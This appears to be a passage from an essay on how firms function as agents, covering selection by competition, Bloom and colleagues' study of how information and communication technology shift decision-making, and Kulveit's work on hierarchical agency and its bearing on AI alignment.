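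Satz and Ferejohn hold that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity", when choice is severely constrained. It can therefore fit firms better than shoppers. A bakery that keeps overpaying for flour will probably close, whereas a shopper can overpay for jam for thirty years and be hardly worse off. Satz and Ferejohn also find political parties much more predictable than individual voters. But the theory can also fit individuals well when their choices are constrained. Peasants on the edge of starvation, for example, choose whatever carries the least risk because a bad harvest could kill them.

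On this view, we can infer a firm's interests from its position in the market, and the prediction still holds if we replace everyone who works there. Satz and Ferejohn don't deny that managers have beliefs and desires, but they warn against inferring a general account of how people think from the theory's success under competition.

Their argument supports Ross, who also allows that competition may keep a firm following a strategy that nobody worked out. The argument does not settle whether the firm has a centre, since a company run by one careful planner and a company that found the right price by chance can survive equally well.

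Competition may not select for profit, though. The economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) showed that the policies that maximise a firm's expected profits do not give it the best chance of surviving. Owners want dividends, so a firm that serves them well keeps only a limited reserve. Suppose each year has an independent one-in-four chance of being bad, one good year refills the reserve, and three bad years in a row bankrupt the firm. Such a firm lasts 84 years on average and is certain to fail eventually. A firm that hoards its earnings might never fail, although its owners would be foolish to want this. Surviving firms may therefore include more hoarders than we would expect if firms maximised profits.

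The discipline also works on whole firms. It can show that the coffee company's prices were bad for the company, but not which division should have given way. Finding that out requires looking at how the firm divides its decisions.

### Which decisions move up and which move down

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) studies what determines how much a head office decides. It begins with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, ambassadors had to make major decisions alone because messages home took so long, while modern ambassadors mostly pass on what their governments have decided. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor.

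Bloom and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how hard it is for a worker to learn to solve a problem from how hard it is to ask someone who already knows how. Workers should solve more problems themselves if learning gets easier, and refer more problems upwards if asking gets easier. The theory comes from earlier work by Garicano, in which workers learn to solve the common problems and managers handle the exceptions.

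To see how this works, suppose we rank a factory's problems from most to least common. A worker who learns the first z of them, where z runs from 0 to 1, has to ask about a share (1 − z)² of the problems that come up. Let a be the cost of learning all of them and h the amount of a manager's time that it would take to answer all of one worker's problems. If a manager costs 1, the factory chooses z to minimise

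a·z + h·(1 − z)²,

which gives 1 − z = a/2h.

| | a | h | Share of problems referred upwards | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 in 16 | 40 |
| Asking gets cheaper | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| Workers' learning gets cheaper | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 in 64 | 160 |

In this example, workers become less independent when communication gets easier and more independent when information gets easier to obtain. With different numbers, easier communication could have the opposite effect on the number of workers per manager, because managers answer more questions but spend less time on each.

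To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues used interviews from the summer of 2006 with plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The firms had 50 to 5,000 employees. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without head office's approval, and who really decided about hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They also asked how much say workers had over the pace of work and the division of tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance. Data on each firm's technology came from a separate commercial database.

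The study compared three technologies:

- **Enterprise resource planning (ERP)** is software that combines a firm's records of orders, stocks, machine failures, staff and finances in one system. Plant managers in firms that used it had more autonomy from head office.
- **Computer-assisted design and manufacturing** helps people on the factory floor solve production problems. Where firms used it, workers had more autonomy and plant managers supervised more people directly.
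- **Intranets**, which the researchers measured by the data lines connecting a firm's sites, make it easier to communicate within the firm. Plant managers in firms with intranets had less autonomy. Workers also seemed to have less, but this result could easily have been due to chance.

The differences are modest: ERP was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers, and intranets with about 0.19 less. The opposite signs are useful evidence against a hidden cause such as good management, which would have to be associated with ERP and more autonomy but fewer intranets to produce the same pattern.

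Bloom and colleagues also looked for differences in technology that were unrelated to how a firm was organised. Continental firms further from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier SAP began, were less likely to use ERP and gave their plant managers less autonomy. For intranets, the researchers used differences between countries in the price of data lines, which matter most in industries that rely on them. Both approaches supported the original findings. But the estimated effects were far larger than in the simple comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that distance and price predicted firms' technology less well than they would have liked. The evidence that ERP itself increases autonomy is therefore moderate, and the evidence about intranets is weaker.

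The results count against two rival explanations. The first is that divisions have their own aims, as in the coffee company, and head office lets them decide only because they know more. Head office should then take decisions back when it gets better information, but ERP was associated with more autonomy for managers. The second is that better communication lets plants coordinate with each other without head office. Intranets should then have increased managers' autonomy, but managers with intranets had less. Bloom and colleagues claim that conflicts of interest and coordination don't explain this pattern, not that they are unimportant.

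In these firms, gathering information centrally does not seem to mean making decisions centrally. ERP brings a firm's information together more thoroughly than almost anything else, yet firms that use it leave more decisions to their plants. An investigator who traced the flow of data to the shared system might mistake it for the centre of control, even though the plant managers who read that data do the hiring. Head office may still be able to take those decisions back, so a full test would have to find out what happens when it tries.

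### Agents made of agents

A firm can want things its employees don't, and it can also want them to change, for example by becoming more loyal. Jan Kulveit, who leads a group that studies systems made up of people and AI, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that we lack good mathematics for such relations between a whole and its parts. He thinks this gap makes it harder to say what an AI system should do when the people it serves have conflicting wishes.

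Following Dennett, Kulveit counts something as an agent if a description of it in terms of goals is short and useful. He is interested in cases where such a description works for both a whole and its parts, as it may for a corporation and its departments. The whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, may have a little agency of its own, but much less than any of its members.

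He wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts as the same type of object, so that we could apply it again one level up. The theory should also represent goals or something like them, and be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts.

In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains why existing tools fall short. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two companies or two people. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine preferences or votes, goes from the parts to the whole, but its result is typically something like a contract rather than another agent. Cartesian frames, a more recent way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, don't include goals. Kulveit thinks the relation between a market and its traders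 is promising to study because each influences the other.

The first requirement may be easier to meet than he suggests. In List and Pettit's framework, each director has a set of yes-or-no judgements, and a board with a good procedure produces another set of the same type. Similarly, if the coffee company always maximised the sum of its two divisions' utility functions, that sum would be a utility function too, and we could add it to those of other companies. But neither a set of judgements nor a utility function is a whole agent, and neither construction describes how the company influences its divisions in turn.

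In Kulveit's example of a cult, the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, yet they approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions match the cult's almost perfectly, so by that measure the group looks like a success. An employee who gives up every weekend for her company and says she loves it raises the same problem. We can't tell from her present preferences whether the company suits her or has changed her.

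A reader of *Hierarchical Agency* objected that economics and psychology understand complex systems by combining many partial tools, without a single formalism. Kulveit replied that his problem is different because he wants to specify how values should change, and a precise theory would be more reliable for this as AI systems become more capable. The objection seems fair for much of what we want to know about firms. The coffee company's bonus scheme needed only ordinary economics, because it changed what the managers earned from each price, not their preferences. If the company instead spent ten years teaching its managers to care about the company, it would be changing preferences that economists normally take as given.
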